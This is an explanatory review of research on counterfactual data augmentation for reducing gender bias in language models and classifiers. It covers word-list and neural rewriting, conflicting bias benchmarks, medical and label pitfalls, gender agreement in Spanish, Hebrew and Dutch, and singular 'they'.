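Context-CDA beats plain CDA by 9.8 points on BERT's combined score, but about 8.5 of those points come from better language ability and only 1.3 from the stereotype score. This split is calculated by giving plain CDA the same language score as Context-CDA and keeping its stereotype score at 58.55, which would make its combined score 65.2. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar count 252 fill-in gender items in StereoSet, and on a set of that size, the improvement from 58.55 to 57.75 would be about two items. On CrowS-Pairs, Context-CDA is four pairs better than plain CDA for BERT and slightly worse for GPT-2.

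The recovery in language ability is still useful. Plain CDA lowered BERT's language score by more than 11 points and left its combined score below that of the untreated model, while Context-CDA lowered the language score by only about a point. The likely reason is that Llama writes fluent, varied prose, but the experiment can't confirm this because it has no control in which Llama rephrased the original sentences without swapping gender.

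Parihar and colleagues also list scores for other ways of reducing bias, and two of these show why readers should check the language score (LMS) along with the stereotype score (SS). A model that chose at random would score 50 on both. INLP, which deletes gender information from a model's vectors, has a nearly perfect SS of 49.16, but its LMS is only 50.25. MABEL, which trains the model further on pairs of sentences that imply one another, also has a near-random LMS of 51.65.

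Two methods that adjust the model's output or vectors, SelfDebias and Sent-debias, have higher combined scores than Context-CDA for both BERT and GPT-2. These figures are hard to compare because the rival scores probably come from a different implementation of the benchmark. GPT-2's language score is 77.46 without debiasing but between 87 and 91 after every rival method, a larger improvement than reducing bias would normally produce.

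Parihar and colleagues also gave GPT-2 the words before the gap in each StereoSet sentence and took the 20 most probable words from a list of about 200 gendered ones. With untreated GPT-2, the most common split was 7 words for men and 13 for women. Both plain CDA and Context-CDA changed this to 8 and 12. Context-CDA, which rephrases the text, gave a more even spread across sentences than plain CDA, which uses a simple word list.

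After further training on specific tasks, the two methods' bias results were also mostly the same. Accuracy with Context-CDA was slightly better on a question-answering task, and equal or slightly better on sentiment and on judging whether one sentence implies another.

### Further training on plain swaps

Hossain and colleagues found that a word list alone can nearly eliminate one kind of measured bias in BERT. Their measure, the mean absolute log of ratio (MALoR), uses sentences such as "[blank] dreams of being a good engineer" and compares the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the blank. With 51 sentence templates *i* and 60 occupations *j*, the score is

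$$\text{MALoR} = \frac{1}{60}\sum_{j=1}^{60}\left|\frac{1}{51}\sum_{i=1}^{51}\log_2\frac{P(\text{he})_{ij}}{P(\text{she})_{ij}}\right|$$

Taking the absolute value for each occupation stops a lean towards women in nursing from cancelling out a lean towards men in engineering. A score of 1 means that one pronoun is typically twice as likely as the other.

To reduce the bias, they collected news sentences that contained one of the 60 occupations and a gendered pronoun or name, and added a swapped copy of each. Each experiment had only about 6,300 to 6,800 sentences. They trained the models on these for 200 passes, separately for each kind of word.

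| Model | "He" and "she": before | After | "His" and "her": before | After | Names: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1.27 | 0.08 | 2.51 | 0.36 | 1.37 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 1.98 | 0.15 | 2.55 | 0.47 | 1.82 | 0.11 |

For BERT-base, the probabilities of "he" and "she" typically differed by a factor of 2.4 before the extra training and by about 6% afterwards. The figures after training are averages of five runs, and the differences between runs were much smaller than the reductions.

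Accuracy on a film-review sentiment task hardly changed. BERT-base scored 92.3% before the treatment and between 92.1% and 92.4% after it. The results also list 98.06% for DistilBERT, a smaller model, which would be a gain of nearly 8 points. This is probably a misprint for 90.86%, which fits the reported significance test. The study uses a strict significance level of 0.01. Four of its nine comparisons would be significant at the more usual 0.05, and three of those four are improvements.

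The swaps were not especially good. In one published pair, a man says of a male treasury secretary, "You should give this guy some tips", and the version about a woman reads "You should give this feminine some tips". The measured bias still fell, which is further evidence that absurd errors do little damage when the model's task is not to write text.

However, the test was easy for this method. The training and test sentences used the same 60 occupations, and Hossain and colleagues tracked progress during training with the same score they reported at the end. They did not test other occupations, so the models may have learned to balance these 60 words without changing much else. They also didn't try a neural rewriter, which could hardly have improved pronoun scores already this close to zero but might have helped with names.

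### Whether the improvement reaches decisions

In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) tested whether a less biased pretrained model leads to a fairer classifier. They took versions of BERT-large and ALBERT-large that other researchers had pretrained with word-list CDA, and fine-tuned them to recognise 14 occupations in Bias in Bios and toxic comments in the Jigsaw data. They fine-tuned these models, and the ordinary versions for comparison, once on the original task data and once on task data augmented with Hall Maudslay and colleagues' names intervention.

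The CDA version of BERT did have less internal bias. Its SEAT effect size was 1.15 instead of 1.68. Little of this reached the classifiers:

| BERT-large pretraining | Task data | Biographies: TPR gap | Biographies: change after a swap | Jigsaw: TPR gap | Jigsaw: FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.118 |
| With CDA | Original | 0.132 | 0.047 | 0.055 | 0.114 |
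| Ordinary | Augmented | 0.122 | 0.008 | 0.027 | 0.065 |
| With CDA | Augmented | 0.116 | 0.007 | 0.026 | 0.038 |

"Change after a swap" is the average change in the classifier's predicted probability when someone swaps the gendered words in a test biography. The figures are averages over ten data splits, and the rate gaps have margins of 0.01 to 0.04.

Pretraining with CDA made almost no difference on its own. For ALBERT, the gap on the biographies rose slightly, from 0.138 to 0.142. Pretraining probably had little effect because the task data still link "she" to nursing, so fine-tuning teaches the model the association again. Augmenting the task data removes the link from the examples the classifier learns from. Augmenting both the pretraining and task data gave the smallest average gaps for BERT, but the extra benefit from pretraining was mostly within the margins of error.

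On the FairFlow study's deliberately skewed data, swapping with a word list that included names removed 59% of the true positive rate gap. On the biography data, for which no such skewing is described, the same kind of list removed about 10%, lowering the gap from 0.135 to 0.122. In the swap test, the augmented classifier had almost stopped reacting to gendered words, so most of the remaining gap must come from other differences between women's and men's biographies, such as the women's college in the earlier example.

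After augmentation, accuracy on the biographies fell by 0.1 points for both women and men. On the Jigsaw comments, it fell by 0.4 points for comments about women and 1.4 points for comments about men. Small losses are expected because the test sets had the same gender imbalance as the training data.

Tokpo and colleagues also checked how much gender information the pretrained models still contained. They trained a simple classifier to separate the vectors of words like "she" from those of words like "he", then applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer". The classifier assigned 78% of the stereotyped words to the stereotypical gender with ordinary BERT and 75% with the CDA version, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The share fell further for ALBERT, from 83% to 63%, but the classifiers built on ALBERT were no fairer.

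Models that are prompted without fine-tuning may behave differently. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews earlier work and finds weak links between internal and task bias in several fine-tuning studies, but stronger links in some studies of prompting and text generation. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same kind of measure for both and found that biases in a pretrained model can carry over to its answers on a task. This makes sense because a prompted model gets no task data that could correct a stereotype or cause the model to relearn one. Rewriting the pretraining text could therefore matter more for such models than it did for BERT.

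### Bias measures that contradict one another

Which method appears to work can depend on the test. Tokpo and colleagues compared SEAT with the log probability bias score (LPBS), which uses sentences with a blank, such as "[blank] is a doctor". LPBS compares how much the job raises or lowers the probability of "he" and of "she", after allowing for how common each word is. Lower scores are better on both tests.

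| Version of BERT-large | SEAT effect size | LPBS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| Pretrained with CDA | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Context-debias | 0.26 | 1.65 |
| Sent-debias | 1.68 | 0.51 |

Context-debias is by far the best method on SEAT, where Sent-debias has no effect. On LPBS, Sent-debias is one of the best methods, while Context-debias makes the bias worse. Context-debias does well on SEAT because it trains the vectors of stereotyped words to be at right angles to those of gendered words, and SEAT measures that angle. Sent-debias does well on LPBS because it removes a gender direction from the model's finished vectors, which makes "he" and "she" similarly likely to fill a blank, whatever job the sentence mentions. CDA is the only one of the three that reduces BERT's measured bias on both tests, which counts in its favour because it wasn't designed around either.

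Zakizadeh and Pilehvar scored a range of models, including versions debiased with CDA, on the gender items of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. These two benchmarks look more alike than SEAT and LPBS do, since both measure whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences. However, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.325, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, and it was not statistically significant.

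Faulty items caused part of the problem. One StereoSet sentence contrasts a "young" with an "old" grandfather, which concerns age, not gender. After an expert removed or edited such items, the correlation rose to 0.447. The benchmarks also covered different stereotypes, with StereoSet concentrating on personality and CrowS-Pairs on behaviour. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar balanced the kinds of stereotype, the correlation reached 0.667. So a method that lowers only one score may have reduced one kind of stereotype, or the scores may differ just because the benchmarks contain different faulty items.

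Qian and colleagues got similarly conflicting results for race. The larger FairBERTa was fairer than RoBERTa on HolisticBias and the WEAT and SEAT tests, but its CrowS-Pairs score was worse, at 57.6 against RoBERTa's 53.9.

Scores on some internal bias tests do correlate with bias in a model's decisions. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five language models and found that their bias on Bias in Bios correlated strongly with one variant of WEAT but less strongly with CrowS-Pairs. Five models are very few for a correlation, and a correlation across models doesn't guarantee that lowering one model's WEAT score will make its decisions fairer. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* found good agreement between WEAT and coreference bias, but still warns against using WEAT as a substitute for measuring coreference bias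 directly, because WEAT might underestimate it.

Tests of a model's outputs also give conflicting results. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) applied ten such tests of occupational gender bias to ten large models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Eight tests detected bias, but they differed on which models were most biased. Agreement between their rankings, measured by Kendall's *W*, was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the 0.12 expected on average from random rankings. The direction of the bias also varied between tests. The models tended to favour women when choosing between equally qualified job candidates, but followed the usual stereotypes in free writing and when interpreting ambiguous pronouns.

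Each test had only 12 to 40 items, and the models may have been too similar to rank. To check this, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models. Several tests then became more internally consistent, but they did not agree more with one another. With so few models, the study can rule out strong agreement between the tests but not weak agreement. A rewriting method's advantage on a single benchmark, such as Context-CDA's on StereoSet, therefore needs confirmation on the task the model will be used for.

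## Facts, labels, other languages and non-binary gender

A fluent rewrite that changes every reference to a person's gender can still be a bad training example, because it may state something false or have a label that no longer fits. Most rewriting methods assume English text and only two genders.

### Invented facts

The Perturber turns Queen Victoria into King Victor, a monarch who never existed. Qian and colleagues defend such rewrites by arguing that researchers have no strict duty to reproduce the world as it is, and could equally create text about a past in which the first person on the moon was non-binary. They aim to weaken the links between gender and everything else, and fictional examples can do this as well as factual ones.

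This is a good defence when the task doesn't depend on who the people are. A rave review of Sue's restaurant is still positive if the owner's name becomes Yitong. But Qian and colleagues warn that their method may not suit misinformation detection, where people's names and genders are among the facts to check. A true statement about Queen Victoria would become a false one about King Victor, but the copy would keep the label "true". They suggest identifying well-known people with an entity-linking program and leaving them unchanged.

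In question answering, a name may appear in both the question and the answer. To change the name the same way throughout, Qian and colleagues join the parts of each example into one text before rewriting it.

The risk is harder to assess for a language model, which learns facts from its training text. FairBERTa's training text contained rewritten passages in place of the originals, so it may have mentioned King Victor where RoBERTa's mentioned Queen Victoria. FairBERTa's scores on the GLUE tasks did not fall, but those tasks cover things like sentiment and grammar and test little knowledge of real people. Adding rewritten copies alongside the originals would at least keep the true version in the training text.

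### Medical conditions that depend on sex

*Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example "she has hot flashes because of menopause", in which a simple swap changes "she" to "he". A rewriter that uses context has no good alternative, because keeping "menopause" describes a very unusual patient and replacing it changes the diagnosis. Qian and colleagues kept such sentences, with the body parts unchanged, to include transgender people. This is reasonable for general text, but in data for a medical system it misrepresents how common a condition is.

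Swapping does more damage when a patient's sex is evidence for a diagnosis. Suppose that 10 of 100 women with sudden pain in the lower abdomen have a pregnancy outside the womb, and that none of 100 men do (invented figures). Adding a swapped copy of each record gives 200 women and 200 men, with 10 cases in each group. Even if the rewriting were flawless, a classifier trained on these records would put the risk at 5% for both sexes, when the true risk is 10% for women and zero for men.

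Researchers who swap gender in medical text often leave out sex-linked cases. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested how five language models rank the urgency of emergency patients. They excluded obstetric cases and did not swap another 22 sex-linked cases. In the remaining 9,346 pairs, changing the patient's gender and first name changed the urgency level 9.9% to 43.8% of the time, depending on the model.

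Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used Llama 3 to swap the gender in whole care notes. Rickman first removed notes about domestic violence and notes that mentioned sex-specific body parts, for example in recording a past mastectomy, because the swapped versions would not describe comparable situations. Before the swap, Llama 3 also copied out every original note with corrected spelling and punctuation, so that both versions would be equally tidy. The same step would be useful for training data, where a classifier might otherwise learn to recognise the swapped notes by their tidiness.

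*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical advice from language models, prompts a model to swap pronouns and words like "mother" and to keep all other medical content exactly as written. This would turn a pregnant woman's record into one that describes a pregnant man.

Those three studies used swapped notes to test models, whereas Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah (2023), in *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on patient phenotyping*, used them for training. They built classifiers to detect depression, alcohol abuse, substance abuse and other psychiatric disorders in hospital notes. The training notes for alcohol abuse included 50 men and 10 women with the condition. When only the gender words changed, the prediction of one classifier trained on the original notes changed for 30 of 210 test notes. Adding copies of the training notes with gender words swapped, using a list of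 six word pairs, significantly reduced this kind of bias.

None of the four conditions is specific to one sex, so the experiment does not test the hardest cases. The test set contained only three women with alcohol problems, so the experiment also provides little evidence about accuracy for this group. Sogancioglu and colleagues define a fair classifier as one that makes the same prediction whatever the patient's gender, although they note that depression is more common in women and alcohol abuse in men.

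*Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias* reports that removing gender from medical word vectors made clinical predictions worse, and concludes that gender contains valuable clinical information. The experiment removed gender instead of swapping it, but both methods stop a model from using gender as a clue. None of these studies trained a model on swapped notes about sex-specific conditions, so they do not show how much harm such notes would do.

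### Labels that no longer fit

Counterfactual augmentation gives "You throw like a girl" and "You throw like a boy" the same label, although the first is an insult and the second hardly is. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. Their example is "That's so gay", which people often use as an insult, unlike "That's so straight". They argue that requiring the same prediction for both can harm the more vulnerable group, because a classifier could meet this requirement by failing to flag the insult.

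They trained toxicity classifiers on 160,000 Wikipedia comments, using 35 words for identity groups as the terms to swap. One classifier used augmentation with copied labels. Another used logit pairing, which adds a penalty to the training loss whenever a comment and its swapped version get different scores:

$$\sum_{x} J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\lvert g(x) - g(x') \rvert$$

Here *J* is the ordinary loss, *g* is the classifier's raw score, *x′* is a randomly swapped version of comment *x*, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the average difference in predicted toxicity between short comments and their swapped versions.

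| Training | Harmless comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.241 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.155 |
| Logit pairing (*λ* = 1) | 0.007 | 0.010 |

Garg and colleagues expected asymmetric pairs to be more common among toxic comments. A good method should therefore close the gap for harmless comments and leave some of it for toxic ones. Augmentation instead closed more of the gap for toxic comments (36%) than for harmless ones (9%).

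They also examined the errors of a classifier trained with a stronger penalty (*λ* = 5). It missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these, about a third, had an asymmetric counterfactual, meaning that their toxicity depended on the group they mentioned. It also caught 20 comments that the ordinary classifier had missed, none of which had an asymmetric counterfactual.

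Garg and colleagues tried swapping only the harmless comments with logit pairing, but the gap for toxic comments still fell to 0.029, because training had made the vectors for different identity words nearly alike. With augmentation, swapping only the harmless comments would leave much of the original bias in place. If most toxic comments in the training set mention women and only the harmless ones are balanced, "she" still predicts toxicity. Some harmless comments would also need a new label after the swap, as when "black power" becomes "white power".

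The correct label can depend on how a project defines hate speech. Qian and colleagues point out that some definitions cover only attacks on minoritised groups, while others cover attacks based on any protected characteristic. If a hateful comment about women is changed to be about men, it may lose the hate speech label under the first definition but keep it under the second.

These errors come from copying the original label, so better rewriting does not prevent them. A perfect rewriter and a word list both turn "girl" into "boy", and the label "insult" is equally wrong for both copies. Someone has to check the labels of the copies or leave out the texts whose label is in doubt. The effect of wrong labels varies between datasets. In the FairFlow study, accuracy on the Jigsaw comments rose after augmentation, so wrong labels were evidently not common enough to outweigh the benefit.

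### False alarms after training on edited posts

*Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) studied counterfactuals that do get a new label. People had edited posts as little as possible to reverse the label, for example by making a sexist tweet harmless. Sen and colleagues trained classifiers with and without these edited posts and tested them on text containing words for gender or other identities. One test used real posts and the other used HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors. The table gives the results for BERT.

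| Task and test | False alarms: original data | With edited posts | Missed cases: original data | With edited posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, real posts | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Hate speech, real posts | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

False alarms rose in three of the four tests, and in all four for a simpler classifier based on word counts. The share of missed cases fell in every test, so the change was partly that the classifiers had become more likely to flag a post. Overall F1 also rose.

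Sen and colleagues attribute the false alarms partly to edits that change the identity word. If replacing "women" is enough to turn a sexist tweet into a harmless one, the classifier learns to associate the word with sexism and then flags harmless tweets that contain it. On HateCheck, BERT models trained only on edits of this kind had the most false alarms, and mixing in other kinds of edits reduced them.

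Qian and colleagues cite this study as a warning about their own method, while noting that the setting is slightly different. The difference is important because gender swapping with copied labels trains a classifier to treat "women" and "men" as interchangeable, whereas the study's edits train it to base its answer on which word appears. The study is therefore not direct evidence that gender swapping causes false alarms, but it does show that a classifier's treatment of identity words depends heavily on the labels of the edited texts.

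### Gender agreement in Spanish and Hebrew

"The German engineer is very skilled" can describe a man or a woman. In Spanish, *El ingeniero alemán es muy experto* describes a man, and *La ingeniera alemana es muy experta* describes a woman. The article and both adjectives have to agree with the noun, so four of the six words change. Swapping only the noun gives *El ingeniera alemán*, which is ungrammatical. In Hebrew, verbs change as well.

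Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, handle this in four steps:

1. A parser works out how the words of a sentence depend on one another. Other tools add each word's dictionary form and grammatical tags, such as "masculine singular".
2. The program changes the gender tag of one noun that refers to a person.
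3. A statistical model works out which other tags must change.
4. Another model produces the new words. Given *experto* and the tags "feminine plural", for example, it produces *expertas*.

The third step uses a Markov random field, a model that scores combinations of linked choices. If word number *i* has the tags *t*ᵢ and depends grammatically on word number *h*(*i*), the probability of a full set of tags for the sentence is proportional to

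$$\prod_{i} \phi_i(t_i)\,\psi_i(t_i, t_{h(i)})$$

The factor *ψ* is large when two linked words, such as an adjective and its noun, have tags that agree. It also depends on the words' parts of speech and the kind of link between them. The factor *φ* is larger when a word keeps its existing tag, so the program changes no more than agreement requires. The model uses only the sentence's grammar, not its words, so unlike a mask filler it cannot replace a woman's job with a more stereotyped one.

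Zmigrod and colleagues tested the method on 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences that native speakers had converted by hand. It produced the correct word form 90% of the time in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, compared with 86% and 84% for simple agreement rules. Its main weakness was missing changes, as it made only about 74% of the necessary tag changes in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew. In *él es un ingeniero y escritor* ("he is an engineer and a writer"), it may change the engineer's gender but leave the writer's, because it cannot identify them as the same person.

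They then trained language models on augmented Wikipedia text in Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian. To measure stereotyping, they compared the log-probabilities of masculine and feminine phrases such as "the good engineer". The method reduced stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. The table shows the log-probabilities for one Spanish example. A number closer to zero means a more probable phrase.

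| Phrase | Original text | With plain swaps | With the four-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *El ingeniero bueno* | −27.6 | −27.8 | −28.5 |
| *La ingeniera buena* | −31.3 | −31.7 | −30.5 |
| *El ingeniera bueno* (ungrammatical) | −32.2 | −27.1 | −33.5 |

The four-step method nearly halved the difference between the two correct phrases, from 3.7 to 2.0. Plain swapping left the difference about the same and made the ungrammatical phrase more probable than either correct one.

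### Translation into Spanish, French and Italian

In *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*, Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023) used the four-step method to improve translation from English. They took sentences with one gendered pronoun and one profession, swapped the pronoun in English and the profession in the translation, and fine-tuned their systems on the original and swapped pairs. They added dictionaries and rules because the existing models handled articles poorly and often left the professions unchanged.

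The test, WinoMT, consists of English sentences in which a pronoun shows the gender of someone with a particular job. The table gives the percentage of translations in which that person's gender is correct.

| Fine-tuning data | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 53.5 | 41.2 |
| 388 handwritten sentences | 76.8 | 78.2 | 56.8 |
| Swapped and original sentences | 77.2 | 70.6 | 57.3 |
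| Both, plus a random sample of ordinary text | 78.8 | 75.1 | 60.2 |

The swapped sentences did about as well as the handwritten ones in Spanish and Italian but worse in French. They lowered BLEU, a measure of general translation quality, by at most 0.3 points, while the handwritten sentences lowered it by up to 1.2.

However, the French system began to translate "she" as *il* ("he"). In one training example, the English changed from "He didn't wait around for the reporter" to "She didn't wait around for the reporter". The French version changed the reporter's gender but kept *il*, so the pair trained the system to translate "she" as *il*. WinoMT does not detect this error because it scores only the gender of the profession. The error did not appear in Spanish or Italian, probably because those languages often omit subject pronouns.

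Naik and colleagues also tried creating the swapped sentences with translation systems, but the results were poorer. One explanation they suggest is that those systems had the same gender bias the new data was meant to correct.

### Dutch experiments

In *Reducing Gender Bias in a Dutch Language Model through Counterfactual Data Substitution*, Nastas (2025) applied word-list substitution, including names, to 619 stories told by children. A coreference program grouped the words referring to each character so that they would change together. Nastas then further trained BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, on either the original or the substituted stories, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to male and female words in 100 stereotyped sentences.

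The model trained on the substituted stories was less biased than the untreated model on 56 sentences and more biased on 44. Nastas gives a *p*-value of 0.090, but the calculation treats the two counts as independent samples. A test that treats them as a split of the same 100 sentences gives roughly 0.25, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The model trained on the original stories was less biased than the untreated one on 62 sentences, which is significant on either calculation. The children's stories may already have been less stereotyped than BERTje's earlier training text, which would have left little for substitution to correct.

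The program also made agreement errors. Dutch has *de jongen* ("the boy") but *het meisje* ("the girl"), so changing only the noun produced the incorrect *de meisje*. A prompted language model can avoid such errors, but its more grammatical posts did not make the classifier fairer in the Dutch hate speech experiment by Bauer and colleagues.

Mask filling could in principle correct articles and adjectives, since the surrounding words show which form fits. But the Spanish sentence about the engineer has four gendered words, so a program that masked all four and filled each blank separately would have more chances to produce a mismatch than it would in English.

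### Singular "they" and genders beyond two

Changing "she" to "they" also affects verbs. "She is a nurse and teaches herself Python" becomes "They are a nurse and teach themselves Python". The reverse change is harder, because a program must first work out whether "they" refers to one person or several. If it refers to one person, that person may be non-binary, and changing "they" to "he" would alter a known gender. The writer may also not have stated a gender, in which case the change would add information.

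PANDA, the collection of human rewrites behind the Perturber, has a single category for these cases, "non-binary/underspecified". Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the two differ, but say the text often doesn't show which is meant. In "every teacher loves their students", the teachers might all be non-binary, they might be a mixed group, or their gender might not matter to the speaker. Sometimes another word helps, as when "his throat" becomes "their throat" and the singular "throat" shows that "their" refers to one person. Qian and colleagues also accept newer pronouns such as "xe" and "ze", which do not have this ambiguity.

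The Perturber picks the new gender at random, so when it changes the gender of a word like "lady", the new gender should be this third category about half the time. FairBERTa's training text therefore probably contained many more uses of singular "they" than RoBERTa's. But FairBERTa's published gender results give only one overall score per test, which doesn't show whether the model handles text about non-binary people any better.

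Tokpo and Calders did not test MBCDA or FairFlow on non-binary gender. Their published sample rewrites for MBCDA change only between male and female, and they built its filter and discriminator for those two genders. For FairFlow, they treat gender as a single contrast between "she" and "he". Starting from "she" and "they" instead would mix singular and plural uses of "they", and the system might learn grammatical number along with gender. The main tests of Context-CDA do not cover non-binary gender either. For example, when Parihar and colleagues counted the gendered words that GPT-2 predicted, they classed every word as male or female.

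Swapping "he" and "she" also leaves biographies that use "they" unchanged. If singular "they" is more common in one occupation than another, that link stays in the training data, as do the links between occupations and any other cues the rewriting misses.

*Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* adds synthetic sentences with singular "they" to reduce bias in grammar correction systems. Its authors believed in 2023 that they were the first to use augmentation for this purpose. Grammar correction avoids the labelling problem because each training example pairs a faulty sentence with its correction, and making the same pronoun change in both keeps the pair valid. The experiment does not show whether adding "they" would make a classifier's decisions about non-binary people fairer.
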